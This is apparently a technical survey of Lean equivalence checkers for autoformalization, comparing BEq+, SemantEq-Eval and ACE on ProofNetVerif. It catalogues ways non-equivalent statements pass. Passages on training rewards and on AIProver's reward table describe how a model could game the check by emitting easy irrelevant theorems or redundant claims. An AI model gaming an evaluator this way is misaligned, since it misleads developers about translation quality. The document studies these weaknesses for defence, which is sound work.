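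Only 322 of the 4,740 translations typecheck (7%), and 174 of those pass the equivalence check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B produced the same number of passing translations, but Claude looks far better in the last column because Qwen3-235B also produced 54 more that typecheck and fail the equivalence check. The two models are equally useful to someone who can discard the failures, but Claude is much better for someone who relies on the typecheck alone. The source system matters less than the model. Of the translations that typecheck, 61.5% of those from HOL Light pass the equivalence check, compared with 52.4% from Rocq and 47.5% from Isabelle.

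Wu and colleagues conclude that typechecking "can substantially overestimate semantic fidelity". They also warn that a failure means only that the search found no proof. The warning matters because 26 of the 148 failures are cases in which the program couldn't extract the theorem from the file. Without those, the pass rate would be 174 of 296, or 59%.

Another 16 failures went through in one direction. In all 16 the reference implies the translation but the program couldn't prove the reverse, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that models tend to weaken statements. They discuss three of these cases, all by DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

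- In the first, the conclusion is x − y = 14238 for natural numbers x and y. The reference converts both to integers before subtracting, and the translation doesn't. 
- In the second, the reference builds a number from its digits with `Nat.ofDigits 10 [0, 1, C, M, A]`, lowest digit first, while the translation writes 10000·A + 1000·M + 100·C + 10·1 + 0.
- In the third, the reference lists its hypotheses separately and the translation joins them with "and". Lean hit a limit on recursion depth during the search.

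Judging by the difference Wu and colleagues describe, all three examples are false rejections. They count only the last two as such and consider the first a genuine weakening, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean gives 0 when the result would be negative. But if x − y is 14238 with natural-number subtraction, then x is larger than y and the integer difference is also 14238, so the two conclusions seem equivalent.

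They also call the two forms in the second example definitionally equal, which would make the failure surprising. But Lean unfolds the first form to 0 + 10·(1 + 10·(C + 10·(M + 10·A))), and turning that into the second requires the distributive law, which Lean can't apply by computation alone when the digits are variables. The first two examples therefore both need a little arithmetic, and the program has no tactics for it. In BEq+, `simp_all_arith!` is meant to handle this kind of remaining arithmetic.

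The explanation they offer for the 16 cases doesn't fit either. They suggest that the models drop hypotheses or use more general types, but both changes usually make a theorem stronger. The translation would then imply the reference and not the other way round, and the program found no cases where the implication held only in that direction.

For 132 translations, the largest group of failures, neither direction of the equivalence was proved. Some of these are surely mistranslations, but others may be faithful translations of a source that differs from the Lean reference. Wu and colleagues matched the four versions of each problem by its identifier, and different people wrote those versions. If the Isabelle version of a problem is about real numbers and the Lean version is about natural numbers, a correct translation of the Isabelle version will fail.

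## When non-equivalent statements pass

When BEq or BEq+ accepts a pair, Lean has verified a proof in each direction, so the two statements are provably equivalent. They can still make different claims, because a proof of "if P then Q" may prove Q without using P.

### Proofs that bypass the antecedent

Any two statements that the library proves are therefore provably equivalent, however unrelated they are. Li and colleagues write this as P ↔ True ↔ Q, where True is the proposition that always holds. For "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational", with the first as the antecedent, a proof could look like this:

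```lean
theorem five : Nat.Prime 5 := by sorry

theorem root : Irrational (√2) := by
  have h := five
  exact irrational_sqrt_two
```

The last line cites Mathlib's theorem that √2 is irrational. The line before it gives the antecedent a new name, `h`, which never occurs again. The proof would work without that line, but it puts `five` into the script, so a program that only looks for the antecedent's name would accept the proof. The proof of the other direction cites Mathlib's theorem that 5 is prime in the same way.

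Two false statements can pass as well. If the library refutes P, then P implies everything, because anything follows from a contradiction. Li and colleagues give the example of "some natural number is both even and not even" and "some real number is both 0 and not 0":

```lean
theorem A : ∃ n : ℕ, Even n ∧ ¬ Even n := by sorry

theorem B : ∃ x : ℝ, x = 0 ∧ x ≠ 0 := by
  obtain ⟨n, h, h'⟩ := A
  exact absurd h h'
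```

This proof depends on the antecedent, since the contradiction comes from it, so even a perfect test of whether a proof uses the antecedent would accept the pair.

Pairs in which both statements are false also occur in real data. BEq+ accepts two candidates for exercise 29.4 in Munkres's topology textbook. Both state that the space of sequences in [0, 1], with the product topology, is not locally compact, which is false because the space is compact. Since BEq+ proved each candidate from the reference, the reference must be false too.

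A statement with contradictory hypotheses is true whatever its conclusion. For example, every real number x with x > 0 and x < 0 satisfies x² = 7. Such a candidate passes against any reference that the prover can prove without using the candidate.

### Candidates that are partly right

Most bad translations overlap with the reference, so the prover has less to prove. For example, the reference might be "√2 is irrational" and the candidate "√2 is irrational and 2 + 2 = 4". To derive the candidate, the prover takes the first half from the reference and proves the second from the library. To derive the reference, it just drops the second half. The prover never has to prove the reference itself, so the same method would work even if the reference were an open problem such as Goldbach's conjecture.

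If the candidate is a special case of the reference, the reference implies it immediately. To prove the converse, the prover has to prove the whole reference from the library, which it can do when the reference is easy. "0 ≤ 7" and "0 ≤ n for every natural number n" are equivalent for this reason. The even-order group theorem without `x ≠ 1` passes in the same way.

For each case, the table lists what the prover must establish from the library alone. R is the reference, C is the candidate and E is an easy claim.

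| Candidate | To derive C from R | To derive R from C |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem unrelated to R | C | R |
| "R and E" | E | nothing |
| "If E then R" | nothing | E |
| A special case of R | nothing | R |
| A statement with contradictory hypotheses | the contradiction | R |
| A false statement, when R is also false | that R is false | that C is false |

Every entry requires a proof, so a stronger prover accepts more non-equivalent pairs. Suppose a prover can prove a share t of a benchmark's references unaided, does equally well on wrong but true candidates, and its success on a candidate is independent of its success on the reference. It can then accept t² of the unrelated candidates and t of the special cases. With t = 20% these shares are 4% and 20%, and with t = 90% they are 81% and 90%.

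Research-level mathematics still offers some protection. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *AIPROVER* that no model proves more than 20% of the 41 recent research theorems in ArXivLean. But a hard reference doesn't protect against a statement that adds a claim to it, because the prover only has to prove the addition.

### Two accepted pairs from ProofNetVerif

BEq+ has safeguards against such proofs, but Li and colleagues show how they fail on two pairs that ProofNetVerif labels as not equivalent. The first exercise is about multiplication of integers modulo n:

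```lean
-- reference
theorem exercise_1_1_4 (n : ℕ) (a b c : ZMod n) :
    (a * b) * c = a * (b * c)

-- candidate
theorem candidate (n : ℕ) (a b c : ℕ) :
    (a * b) % n * (c % n) % n = a * b * c % n
```

`ZMod n` is Lean's type for the integers modulo n, and `%` gives the remainder after division. The reference is the associative law. The candidate states that reducing a · b and c modulo n before multiplying them does not change the remainder. Lean parses `a * b * c` as `(a * b) * c`, so both sides of the candidate group the factors the same way, and the candidate does not state the associative law.

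To derive the reference from the candidate, BEq+ runs the following steps, in which `base_theorem` is the antecedent:

```lean
convert base_theorem using 0  -- compare the two statements as wholes
simp_all_arith!               -- the candidate drops out
noncomm_ring                  -- proves the associative law
```

At depth 0, `convert` replaces the goal with the claim that the goal and the antecedent are equivalent as propositions, without matching up the parts of the two statements. Proving both statements is enough to prove this claim. The simplifier proves the candidate, which leaves only the reference, and `noncomm_ring` proves that from the laws of rings.

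The proof in the other direction is odder, because it uses the reference only to prove the reference. The goal is now the candidate, but after the same first two steps the simplifier has dealt with it, and the associative law again remains to be proved. BEq+ proves that law by citing `base_theorem`, which in this direction is the associative law.

The second pair comes from exercise 2.19(a) in Rudin's analysis textbook, shown here with different variable names:

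```lean
-- reference
theorem rudin_ref {M : Type*} [MetricSpace M] (S T : Set M)
    (hS : IsClosed S) (hT : IsClosed T) (hST : Disjoint S T) :
    SeparatedNhds S T

-- candidate
theorem rudin_cand {M : Type*} [MetricSpace M] {S T : Set M}
    (hS : IsClosed S) (hT : IsClosed T) (h : S ∩ T = ∅) :
    Disjoint S T
```

According to the reference, disjoint closed sets in a metric space have disjoint open neighbourhoods. The candidate only concludes that two sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which repeats its own hypothesis. Here is how BEq+ derives the reference from it:

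```lean
have hd : Disjoint S T := by apply_rules [base_theorem]
exact NormalSpace.normal S T hS hT hd
```

The first line offers the candidate to prove that S and T are disjoint. But `apply_rules` can also use the goal's hypotheses, and `hST` is the fact it needs, so Lean uses `hST` instead of the candidate. The second line proves the reference with a library theorem about closed sets. The finished proof term doesn't contain `base_theorem`, even though the script names it.

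In the other direction the antecedent does reach the proof term:

```lean
have hsep :=
  base_theorem S T hS hT (Set.disjoint_iff_inter_eq_empty.mpr h)
exact SeparatedNhds.disjoint hsep
```

To apply the reference, the script must first prove that S and T are disjoint, which it does using `h`. This is already the goal, but the script then derives disjoint neighbourhoods from the reference and concludes from them that S and T are disjoint.

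These four proofs show why looking for a name is a weak test. Li and colleagues point out that BEq+ applies it only to the result of its first `exact?`. The later steps write the antecedent's name into the script themselves. Searching the proof term instead would catch the first Rudin proof and reject that pair. It would still accept the pair about integers modulo n, because `convert` builds the antecedent into the term in both directions.

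The simpler BEq_L skips these later steps. Poiroux and colleagues found that it accepted no non-equivalent statements on ProofNetVerif, but its recall is much lower.

### One hundred non-equivalent pairs

Li and colleagues assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs to test the safeguards in their program, and ran BEq+ on the same pairs. Fifty come from the test split of ProofNetVerif. They built each of the other 50 from a real statement, either by adding a claim to it or by pairing it with a different statement. They chose added claims and partner statements that are easy to prove from the library, so that a checker could not reject a pair merely because it was too weak to find a proof.

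| Type of pair | Example or description | Pairs | Accepted by BEq+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark pairs | The two pairs above | 50 | 10 |
| Added claim | An extra fact, an extra hypothesis or a tighter bound | 18 | 18 |
| Neighbouring theorem | Lagrange's theorem and Cauchy's theorem | 14 | 9 |
| Unrelated true fact | "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" | 14 | 13 |
| Contradictory hypotheses | A vacuous partner statement | 4 | 4 |
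| All | | 100 | 54 |

BEq+ accepts 44 of the 50 constructed pairs. The restrictions meant to distinguish it from provable equivalence do little when both statements are easy to prove.

Some of the 18 added claims may not count as errors, since a reader might call a redundant but true addition clumsy rather than wrong. Li and colleagues don't treat every redundancy as an error. They label some pairs equivalent even though the candidate has an extra hypothesis that the library can prove, such as the continuity of the identity function. But BEq+ also accepts 26 of the other 32 constructed pairs, and it is hard to defend, for example, Lagrange's theorem as a translation of Cauchy's.

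Whether two statements are labelled equivalent can depend on small choices in how they are formalized. Problem 1 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all functions from the positive reals to the positive reals that satisfy an equation and a limit condition. The answer is f(x) = 1/x. The reference uses a type of positive reals, so its functions are positive automatically. The candidate uses all real numbers and lists positivity among the conditions that characterize the solution, so it also claims that every function in the solution set is positive. The reference never states this. A hand-written Lean proof shows that the two are logically equivalent, and Li and colleagues at first labelled them equivalent, but later changed the label because of the extra claim. The new label is strict, since both versions read as formalizations of the problem.

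Li and colleagues state that the set does not estimate how often such pairs occur in practice. Even the benchmark pairs are not a representative sample, because they include all ten non-equivalent pairs that BEq+ accepts in the test split and only 40 of those it rejects. By Li and colleagues' revised labels, BEq+ accepts ten of the 934 non-equivalent pairs in the whole split, or about 1%.

Added claims show the same gap between constructed and real pairs. An extra claim is the most common defect among the 102 test pairs that Li and colleagues relabelled as non-equivalent, yet BEq+ accepts only two of the 102, the false Munkres statements. Apparently, the claims that translation models add are harder to prove than those in the constructed set, or appear in statements that BEq+ can't handle for other reasons. Selection also explains part of the effect, because most of the 102 came up for review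 after other programs had failed to certify them.

A false acceptance rate of 1% can still distort the score of a weak system. In the test split, where 28% of the pairs are equivalent, the ten non-equivalent pairs that BEq+ accepts make up 4% of all accepted pairs. If a system translated only 50 of 1,000 statements correctly, BEq+ would, at the same error rates, accept about 31 of the 50 correct translations and about ten of the 950 incorrect ones, so about a quarter of the accepted translations would be wrong.

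The rate could also rise if developers train a model to pass the check. Li and colleagues warn that a model learns to produce unfaithful statements if its evaluator accepts them. Easy theorems and redundant claims might be rare in ordinary output but become common once training rewards them.

### The BEq+ repair

According to Li and colleagues, Simon Sorg found a non-equivalent pair that BEq+ accepted, and Poiroux and colleagues fixed the fault by adding a guard that is now the default. Sorg's pair is one of the 14 unrelated true facts among the 100 pairs. BEq+ rejects it because of the guard but accepts the other 13.

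So in this class, the repair stops only the pair that prompted it. The test is small, with fourteen pairs, and the researchers who built it were developing a competing program. But the result is unsurprising, because BEq+ can reach a proof by several routes, most of them ending in strong tactics, and blocking one leaves others open.

### Rejecting statements that are provable alone

A stricter rule would count both directions of the check as failed whenever the prover can prove either statement alone. This could help in training, where a model may learn to exploit the check. An extended version of BEq+ supplies part of the reward used to train AIProver, Jana and colleagues' system for translating research-level theorems together with their proofs.

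The reward scheme shows what the rule could prevent. For output that Lean accepts, the reward depends on whether the proof is complete and on how many directions of the equivalence the program can prove:

| Output | Neither direction | One direction | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proof | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Complete proof | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1 |

A model might return an easy, irrelevant theorem with a complete proof. Without the rule, the check may well derive this theorem from the reference, because it can prove the theorem without using the reference. The answer would then score 0.60, more than the 0.50 for translating the right theorem and leaving its proof unfinished. With the rule, the irrelevant theorem would score only 0.30.

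The rule rejects unrelated theorems, special cases of easy references and candidates with contradictory hypotheses, if the test for "provable alone" is at least as strong as the equivalence search. It also rejects both ProofNetVerif pairs above. It doesn't reject a candidate that adds an easy claim to a hard reference, because neither statement is provable alone. It also doesn't reject pairs in which the candidate and the reference are both false.

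The rule also rejects correct translations of easy theorems. The associative law modulo n is provable from the library, so the rule rejects every translation of that exercise. A candidate that states a · (b · c) = (a · b) · c, with the two sides exchanged, fails. An exact copy of the reference also fails, unless the program first accepts definitionally equal pairs. The same happens with the Rudin exercise, because a library theorem proves it in one step. More generally, the rule rejects correct translations of textbook exercises that Mathlib already contains as lemmas, routine calculations, and facts that follow directly from a definition.

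If AIProver's reward included the rule, a correct translation of such a theorem with a complete proof would score 0.30 instead of at least 0.90. A proof of something irrelevant would also score 0.30, so the reward would give the model no signal about whether it translated the theorem correctly.

AIProver's training data include 18,757 reference theorems from Mathlib and CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, so each already has a proof in one of the two libraries. If the prover could search the part of the library that contains the original theorem, it could prove every one of these references without using the translation, and the test would reject every translation. The test could work on such data only if the program hid the original theorem and any close variants from the prover.

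A better prover also makes the rule reject more pairs. If the prover were perfect, any two theorems would count as equivalent without the rule, and the rule would reject every such pair. The rule is useful only for statements the prover cannot prove on their own. Acceptance is more informative for these, because the prover could not have proved either statement without the other. When the prover can prove the statements separately, "undecided" would be a fairer verdict than "not equivalent", and a person or a model judge would have to compare them.

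## Restricting which proofs count as evidence of equivalence

AIProver's equivalence check includes a rule of this kind. Jana and colleagues added it because the candidate 3 + 0 = 3 passes BEq+ in both directions against the reference "n + 0 = n for every n". The rule depends only on how easy the statements are. Other proposals from 2026 involve examining the equivalence proof itself or comparing the statements part by part.

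*Beyond Compilation* uses a fixed program to decide which equivalence proofs count. The program requires each direction to use its hypothesis and allows only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out `sorry`. Claude Opus 5.5 agents tried to prove pairs of translations equivalent, to check how consistently GPT-5.2 had judged them. GPT-5.2 had accepted one translation and rejected the other in ten pairs, and the agents proved nine of these pairs equivalent in Lean. In one pair the two texts were identical, yet GPT-5.2 scored them 10 and 2.

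A proof can still use a hypothesis it doesn't need, as BEq+'s proofs for the associative law modulo n do. *Beyond Compilation* therefore treats an equivalence proof as support for a translation, not as proof that it makes the same claim.

### The four steps of SemantEq

Li and colleagues define their relation, SemantEq, by the steps allowed in getting from one statement to another. A stronger prover may find more of these steps, but it can't change which steps are allowed.

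The definition treats two statements as the same if they differ only in the names of bound variables or in whether definitions are unfolded. In this definition, an atom is a smallest part of a statement that has a truth value, such as x = 2 or "U is open". A bridge is a library theorem whose conclusion is an equation or an "if and only if". Laws of pure logic don't count as bridges, and nobody selects the bridges by hand.

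Logical rearrangement replaces part of a statement with something that has the same atoms and is equivalent to it whatever the atoms mean. For example, "A and B" can become "B and A", and "if P then Q" can become "if not Q then not P". Every atom must affect the truth value, so A can't become "A and (B or not B)". Changing x = y to y = x requires a bridge instead, because they are different atoms.

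Bridge rewriting replaces one side of a bridge with the other. For example, Mathlib's `Nat.even_iff` is the theorem that n is even if and only if n % 2 = 0. One rewrite with it turns `sQ`, the version of the even-order group theorem that uses `Even`, into `sP`, the version that uses a remainder, and the reverse rewrite turns `sP` back into `sQ`. If a bridge has hypotheses, they must be proved from the library where the rewrite takes place.

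A change of variables either adds an unused "for all" variable or replaces an existing one with a term. For example, adding a variable y to "x² ≥ 0 for every real x" and then replacing x with y − 1 gives "(y − 1)² ≥ 0 for every real y". Adding a variable x, replacing y with x + 1, and using a bridge to simplify x + 1 − 1 gives back the original statement. If the variable stands for a structure, such as a topology on a set, its replacement must be a structure that the statement already has on that set.

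Structural weakening removes information from a statement. It can drop one side of an "and", add an alternative with "or", replace a particular object with "there exists", or add a hypothesis. It can also remove a hypothesis if the others imply it by logic alone. For example, "x = 2 and y = 3" may become "x = 2", but not the reverse.

P and Q are SemantEq if a chain of allowed steps leads from P to Q and another leads from Q to P. The definition requires both chains because some of these steps lose information.

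### A chain in each direction

Li and colleagues work through a common case in which one translation is about natural numbers and the other is about nonnegative integers. In the chains below, `P` is any property of integers, such as "z² + z is even", and `↑n` is the natural number `n` read as an integer. The type `{z : ℤ // 0 ≤ z}` contains the nonnegative integers, each paired with a proof that it is nonnegative, and `w.val` is the integer in the pair `w`. The function `toNat` turns a nonnegative integer into the matching natural number.

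```lean
∀ n : ℕ, P ↑n
-- add an unused variable w
∀ w : {z : ℤ // 0 ≤ z}, ∀ n : ℕ, P ↑n
-- set n to w.val.toNat
∀ w : {z : ℤ // 0 ≤ z}, P ↑(w.val.toNat)
-- bridge Int.toNat_of_nonneg: if 0 ≤ z then ↑(z.toNat) = z
∀ w : {z : ℤ // 0 ≤ z}, P w.val
-- bridge Subtype.forall, then unfolding
∀ z : ℤ, 0 ≤ z → P z
```

To go back, one would naturally set z to `↑n`, which gives `0 ≤ ↑n → P ↑n`. The remaining hypothesis is always true, but that is a fact about numbers, not about logic, so no step simply removes it. A different chain avoids the problem:

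```lean
∀ z : ℤ, 0 ≤ z → P z
-- unfolding: Set.Ici 0 is the set of all z with 0 ≤ z
∀ z ∈ Set.Ici (0 : ℤ), P z
-- bridge Nat.range_cast_int: this set is the range of the map n ↦ ↑n
∀ z ∈ Set.range (fun n : ℕ => (n : ℤ)), P z
-- bridge Set.forall_mem_range
∀ n : ℕ, P ↑n
```

Every step of this second chain is reversible, so reading it upwards also proves the first direction. The longer chain is useful mainly for illustrating a change of variables. `Nat.range_cast_int` contains the fact that natural numbers are nonnegative, which the definition would not accept as a separate fact. So whether two statements are SemantEq can depend on whether the library contains a fact in the form of an equation.

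### What the two propositions prove

Li and colleagues prove two propositions about SemantEq. The first is that it is an equivalence relation and that related statements are provably equivalent. Each step turns a statement into one it implies, so a chain from P to Q gives a proof of "if P then Q". The relation is transitive because two chains can be joined end to end, although, as with BEq, a program can still fail to find the longer chain.

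The second proposition is that, without bridges, the relation is strictly narrower than provable equivalence. For example, "0 ≤ x for every natural number x" is provably equivalent to the same statement followed by "and x = x for every natural number x", because both are theorems. But no chain without bridges leads from the shorter statement to the longer one. Steps other than bridges preserve truth whatever the symbols mean, and if ≤ always held and = never held, the shorter statement would be true and the longer one false.

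Neither proposition limits what bridges can do. Li and colleagues assume that equations and biconditionals in a well-developed library record what mathematicians regard as the same thing, so rewriting with them changes a statement's form but not its content. They admit that Mathlib doesn't always fit this assumption but consider it close enough. They also acknowledge that a bridge with hypotheses can connect any two statements the library proves equivalent.

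The assumption fails even for the commutative law, "x + y = y + x for all x and y", because the law is itself a bridge. Using it to rewrite the left side gives "y + x = y + x", and rewriting in reverse recovers the original statement. The definition therefore makes the commutative law equivalent to a triviality, and the same argument works for every equation in the library. `Nat.even_iff` connects two ways of writing one idea, but many other equations in Mathlib are discoveries, and using them as rewrites removes their content.

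### The search and its four audits

SemantEq-Eval, the program that searches for chains, uses no language model. If the candidate and the reference are definitionally equal, it accepts the pair at once, so 1 + 1 = 2 passes as a translation of 2 = 2. Otherwise it works through five stages in each direction, from cheap to expensive, until one of them succeeds:

1. It applies the antecedent directly to the goal.
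2. It rewrites both statements into a standard form, using a fixed list of logical identities and conversions between number types.
3. It takes both statements apart and matches the pieces.
4. It looks up library equations and biconditionals whose sides match parts of the statements.
5. It rewrites the goal or the antecedent with them, one bridge at a time.

The stages before the lookup settle about three quarters of all directions. By default, the program does not apply more than one looked-up bridge in a row. In one pair, the reference divides a sum by 90 and the candidate divides each term by 90. Proving the two equivalent takes two bridges, so SemantEq-Eval accepts the pair only with a deeper search.

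Lean's own tactics carry out the stages, and they may build a proof in an unintended way. Four audits guard against this.

The relevance audit runs before the search. It splits the goal into parts, exempts those that the antecedent also states, and tries to prove the others without the antecedent. If it proves any of them, it rejects that direction of the equivalence. This catches the candidate "√2 is irrational and 2 + 2 = 4", because 2 + 2 = 4 is provable alone. Unlike AIProver's rule, the audit can accept a correct translation of an easy theorem, since the shared part is exempt. It should also reject y + x = y + x as a match for the commutative law.

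Proof-term grading lists every theorem in the finished proof term, including those inside helper lemmas that tactics create. It allows the antecedent, rules of logic, bridges and a few harmless extras, such as sixteen basic facts about numbers. Mathlib's theorem that √2 is irrational is not a bridge because it is neither an equation nor a biconditional, so a proof that cites it fails.

The explosion check rejects a proof that derives a contradiction and concludes the goal from it. It still allows ordinary proofs of negations, which show "not Q" by assuming Q and deriving a contradiction.

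Antecedent-free replay repeats the successful transformation without the antecedent. If the goal still follows, the program discards the proof.

Li and colleagues measured what each audit contributes by removing the audits one at a time and running the program on their 100 non-equivalent pairs. The table shows how many pairs the program wrongly accepted as equivalent.

| Audits in use | Benchmark pairs (50) | Added claim (18) | Neighbouring theorem (14) | Unrelated fact (14) | Contradictory hypotheses (4) | All (100) |
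|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No relevance audit | 0 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| No proof-term grading | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| No explosion check | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| No replay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| None | 2 | 17 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 35 |
| BEq+, for comparison | 10 | 18 | 9 | 13 | 4 | 54 |

The relevance audit accounts for most of the audits' rejections, nearly all of them for added claims. Even with no audits, the restricted search accepts 19 fewer pairs than BEq+. Removing all four audits at once admits three more pairs than removing each one separately does in total, so some pairs fail more than one audit.

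The zero in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks because Li and colleagues modelled the constructed pairs on failures they already knew about and built the audits to stop such failures. SemantEq-Eval accepts at least one bad pair outside the set, based on an exercise from Munkres's topology textbook. The candidate assumes an order on the space that its conclusion never uses. To derive the reference, SemantEq-Eval has to supply an order, and Lean constructs one from the topology. The definition forbids this, but the program has no audit for it.

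### Comparison with BEq+ on ProofNetVerif

Li and colleagues also ran both programs on 1,303 pairs from the ProofNetVerif test split and scored the results against both the published labels and their own revised ones.

| Labels | Program | Correct acceptances | False acceptances | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | SemantEq-Eval | 242 | 0 | 100% | 51.4% |
| Published | BEq+ | 230 | 8 | 96.6% | 48.8% |
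| Revised | SemantEq-Eval | 242 | 0 | 100% | 65.6% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 228 | 10 | 95.8% | 61.8% |

SemantEq-Eval is ahead on both measures with either set of labels, but its lead in recall is small. None of its 242 acceptances was wrong, though its true error rate among acceptances could still be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. It is also slower, averaging 30.5 seconds per pair on a set of 407 equivalent pairs, against 6.3 for BEq+, although half of the pairs took it two seconds or less. The main reason to prefer it is its resistance to easy theorems and added claims, which matters most when the check is used as a training reward.

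### Proofs written by GPT-5.6 Sol

A language model can find proofs that a fixed search can't, but it is also better at proving things it shouldn't. Li and colleagues tested both effects on 511 pairs, of which they consider 407 equivalent and 104 not. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a proof of each direction under four different prompts:

- The expedient prompt asks for the shortest proof that compiles and permits the model to ignore the antecedent.
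- The unrestricted prompt accepts any proof that compiles.
- The faithful prompt asks the model to derive every part of the goal from the antecedent, with library theorems only as bridges.
- The rewrite prompt adds that the proof should consist of rewriting steps where possible.

The model's proofs compiled in both directions for 43 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs under the expedient prompt and for 45 under the unrestricted prompt. All 104 pairs were originally labeled "equivalent", so their statements are unusually close, and the share may be lower for ordinary mistranslations.

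SemantEq-ProofAudit decides which of the model's proofs count. It assigns each position in the proof term one of three roles: part of the main line of reasoning, something the proof supplies to the antecedent, or the justification of a rewrite. A library theorem may be acceptable in one role and not in another. For example, an exercise from Artin's algebra textbook states that the centre of a product of two groups is isomorphic to the product of their centres. (The centre consists of the elements that commute with all others.) The candidate states that the two are equal as sets. With the reference as the antecedent, here named `artin`, the model derived the candidate like this:

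```lean
  rcases artin (G := G) (H := H) with ⟨_e⟩
  exact Set.center_prod
```

The first line unpacks the antecedent into `_e`, which the proof never uses again. `Set.center_prod` is an equation, so it could justify a rewrite, but here it is the goal itself, so the proof fails the audit.

Other unacceptable proofs depend on the antecedent but apply it to something unrelated. Exercise 1.4 in Rudin's analysis textbook states that if x is a lower bound and y an upper bound of a nonempty set, then x ≤ y. The reference covers partial orders, in which some elements may not be comparable. The candidate covers only linear orders, so it should be too weak to give the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol still proved the reference by applying the candidate to propositions, which form a linear order if "p ≤ q" means "p implies q". It took an element a of the original set and formed a new set containing only the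 proposition "x ≤ a". "True" is a lower bound of this new set, since x ≤ a holds. The proposition "x ≤ y" is an upper bound, since a ≤ y. The candidate then shows that "True" implies "x ≤ y", which proves the reference. Lean accepts the argument, but SemantEq-ProofAudit rejects it because the reference does not involve an order on propositions.

The audit certified none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs under any prompt. Here are the results for the 407 equivalent ones.

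| Method | Pairs accepted | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 245 | 60.2% |
| SemantEq-Eval | 266 | 65.4% |
| Audit, expedient prompt | 309 | 75.9% |
| Audit, unrestricted prompt | 322 | 79.1% |
| Audit, faithful prompt | 330 | 81.1% |
| Audit, rewrite prompt | 329 | 80.8% |

Prompting the model with detailed instructions to write faithful proofs gained only eight pairs over giving it no instructions. The search and the model complement each other slightly, and a checker that accepted a pair if either method did would reach 341 of the 407 pairs (83.8%).

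Unlike the definition, the audit lets a library fact satisfy a hypothesis of the antecedent, such as 0 ≤ `↑n` in the chain about integers. Allowing such a fact only when it draws on one of the goal's own hypotheses or on the antecedent lowers the best count from 330 to 323. Disallowing every such use lowers it to 303. Even then the audit would accept many more pairs than SemantEq-Eval, so the gain doesn't depend on this leniency.

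The recall gain is convincing, but the perfect rejection of bad pairs is less so, because Li and colleagues selected most of the 104 partly using the audit's failures to certify pairs. They also assigned the labels themselves and tested one model in a single session per pair and prompt. They did not let the model see the audit's verdicts and try again, which might raise recall but would also give it a chance to find gaps in the rules.

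They tried such a loop on one pair, the 1983 olympiad problem in which the candidate states positivity as part of its conclusion. After each rejection, a model revised the proof using the audit's reasons. Four rounds removed every fault except one, which came from the positivity claim. When they moved positivity into a hypothesis, the audit certified both directions. The reasons for a rejection can therefore help locate a difference between two statements. Someone must still judge whether this difference makes the original candidate wrong, and here the audit influenced the label it would later be scored against.

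### Structure-Aware Equivalence

Yu and colleagues restrict what there is to prove, not how to prove it. Their relation, Structure-Aware Equivalence (SAE), compares hypotheses with hypotheses and conclusions with conclusions. A program first puts each statement into the form

for all (or for some) x₁, …, xₙ: if H₁ and … and Hₘ, then C.

It then looks for an alignment, a one-to-one matching of the two statements' variables that respects their types and keeps "for all" apart from "there exists". If both statements have hypotheses, they are equivalent when under one and the same alignment

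(H₁ and … and Hₘ) ↔ (H′₁ and … and H′ₖ), and C ↔ C′.

Lean must prove both biconditionals for all values of the variables, without assuming any of the hypotheses. For example, "if x > 0 then x + y > 0" matches "if b > 0 then a + b > 0" for natural numbers when x is paired with b and y with a.

For real x, "if x > 1 then x² > 1" and "if x > 1 then x > 1 and x² > 1" are provably equivalent, because the second only repeats its hypothesis in the conclusion. They are not structure-aware equivalent, because their conclusions are not equivalent without the hypothesis. At x = −2, x² > 1 holds but "x > 1 and x² > 1" does not.

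For statements without hypotheses, the rule is stricter. Both conclusions must have the same pattern of "and", "or" and "if and only if", and their matching parts must state the same relation between provably equal quantities. The parts may be in a different order, and a relation may be reversed, so a < b matches b > a. But a < b doesn't match a + 1 < b + 1, since a and a + 1 are different numbers. A statement with hypotheses never matches one without them.

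ACE, the program that tests this relation, can use different provers and reports "equivalent", "not equivalent" or "inconclusive". Yu and colleagues tested it on ProofNetVerif after reviewing the 1,127 well-formed pairs labeled "equivalent". GPT-6 Astra proposed a classification for each pair, and people checked it without using the verdicts of the programs under test. They confirmed 787 labels and disputed 340, most often because the conclusion or the mathematical domain had changed. The table shows the share of the confirmed and disputed pairs that each method accepts. LeanScorer is a model judge that compares the candidate with the English.

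| Method | Confirmed equivalent (787) | Disputed (340) | Labelled non-equivalent (2,236) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with Aesop, a Lean proof search | 56.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| ACE with GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| BEq+ | 60.7% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| BEq+ with GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.9% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| LeanScorer with GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.4% | 43.8% | 5.1% |

On this benchmark, ACE has no clear advantage over ordinary BEq+ until a stronger prover is added. Without one, ACE accepts slightly fewer good translations, and both accept almost none of the pairs labeled non-equivalent. Adding GPT-5.6 Luna raises the number of these pairs that BEq+ accepts from 2 to 16, but raises the share ACE accepts only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

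The figure for ordinary BEq+ is oddly low. Using the published labels, Li and colleagues counted eight false acceptances in the test split alone, while Yu and colleagues found two in both splits together. Differences in setup may explain the gap, but it is a reason not to rely on a single published precision figure for BEq+.

ACE's "not equivalent" verdict also needs careful interpretation, because it means only that the two statements don't have matching structures. They may still make the same claim. With GPT-5.6 Luna, ACE gave this verdict to 31.9% of the confirmed equivalent pairs.

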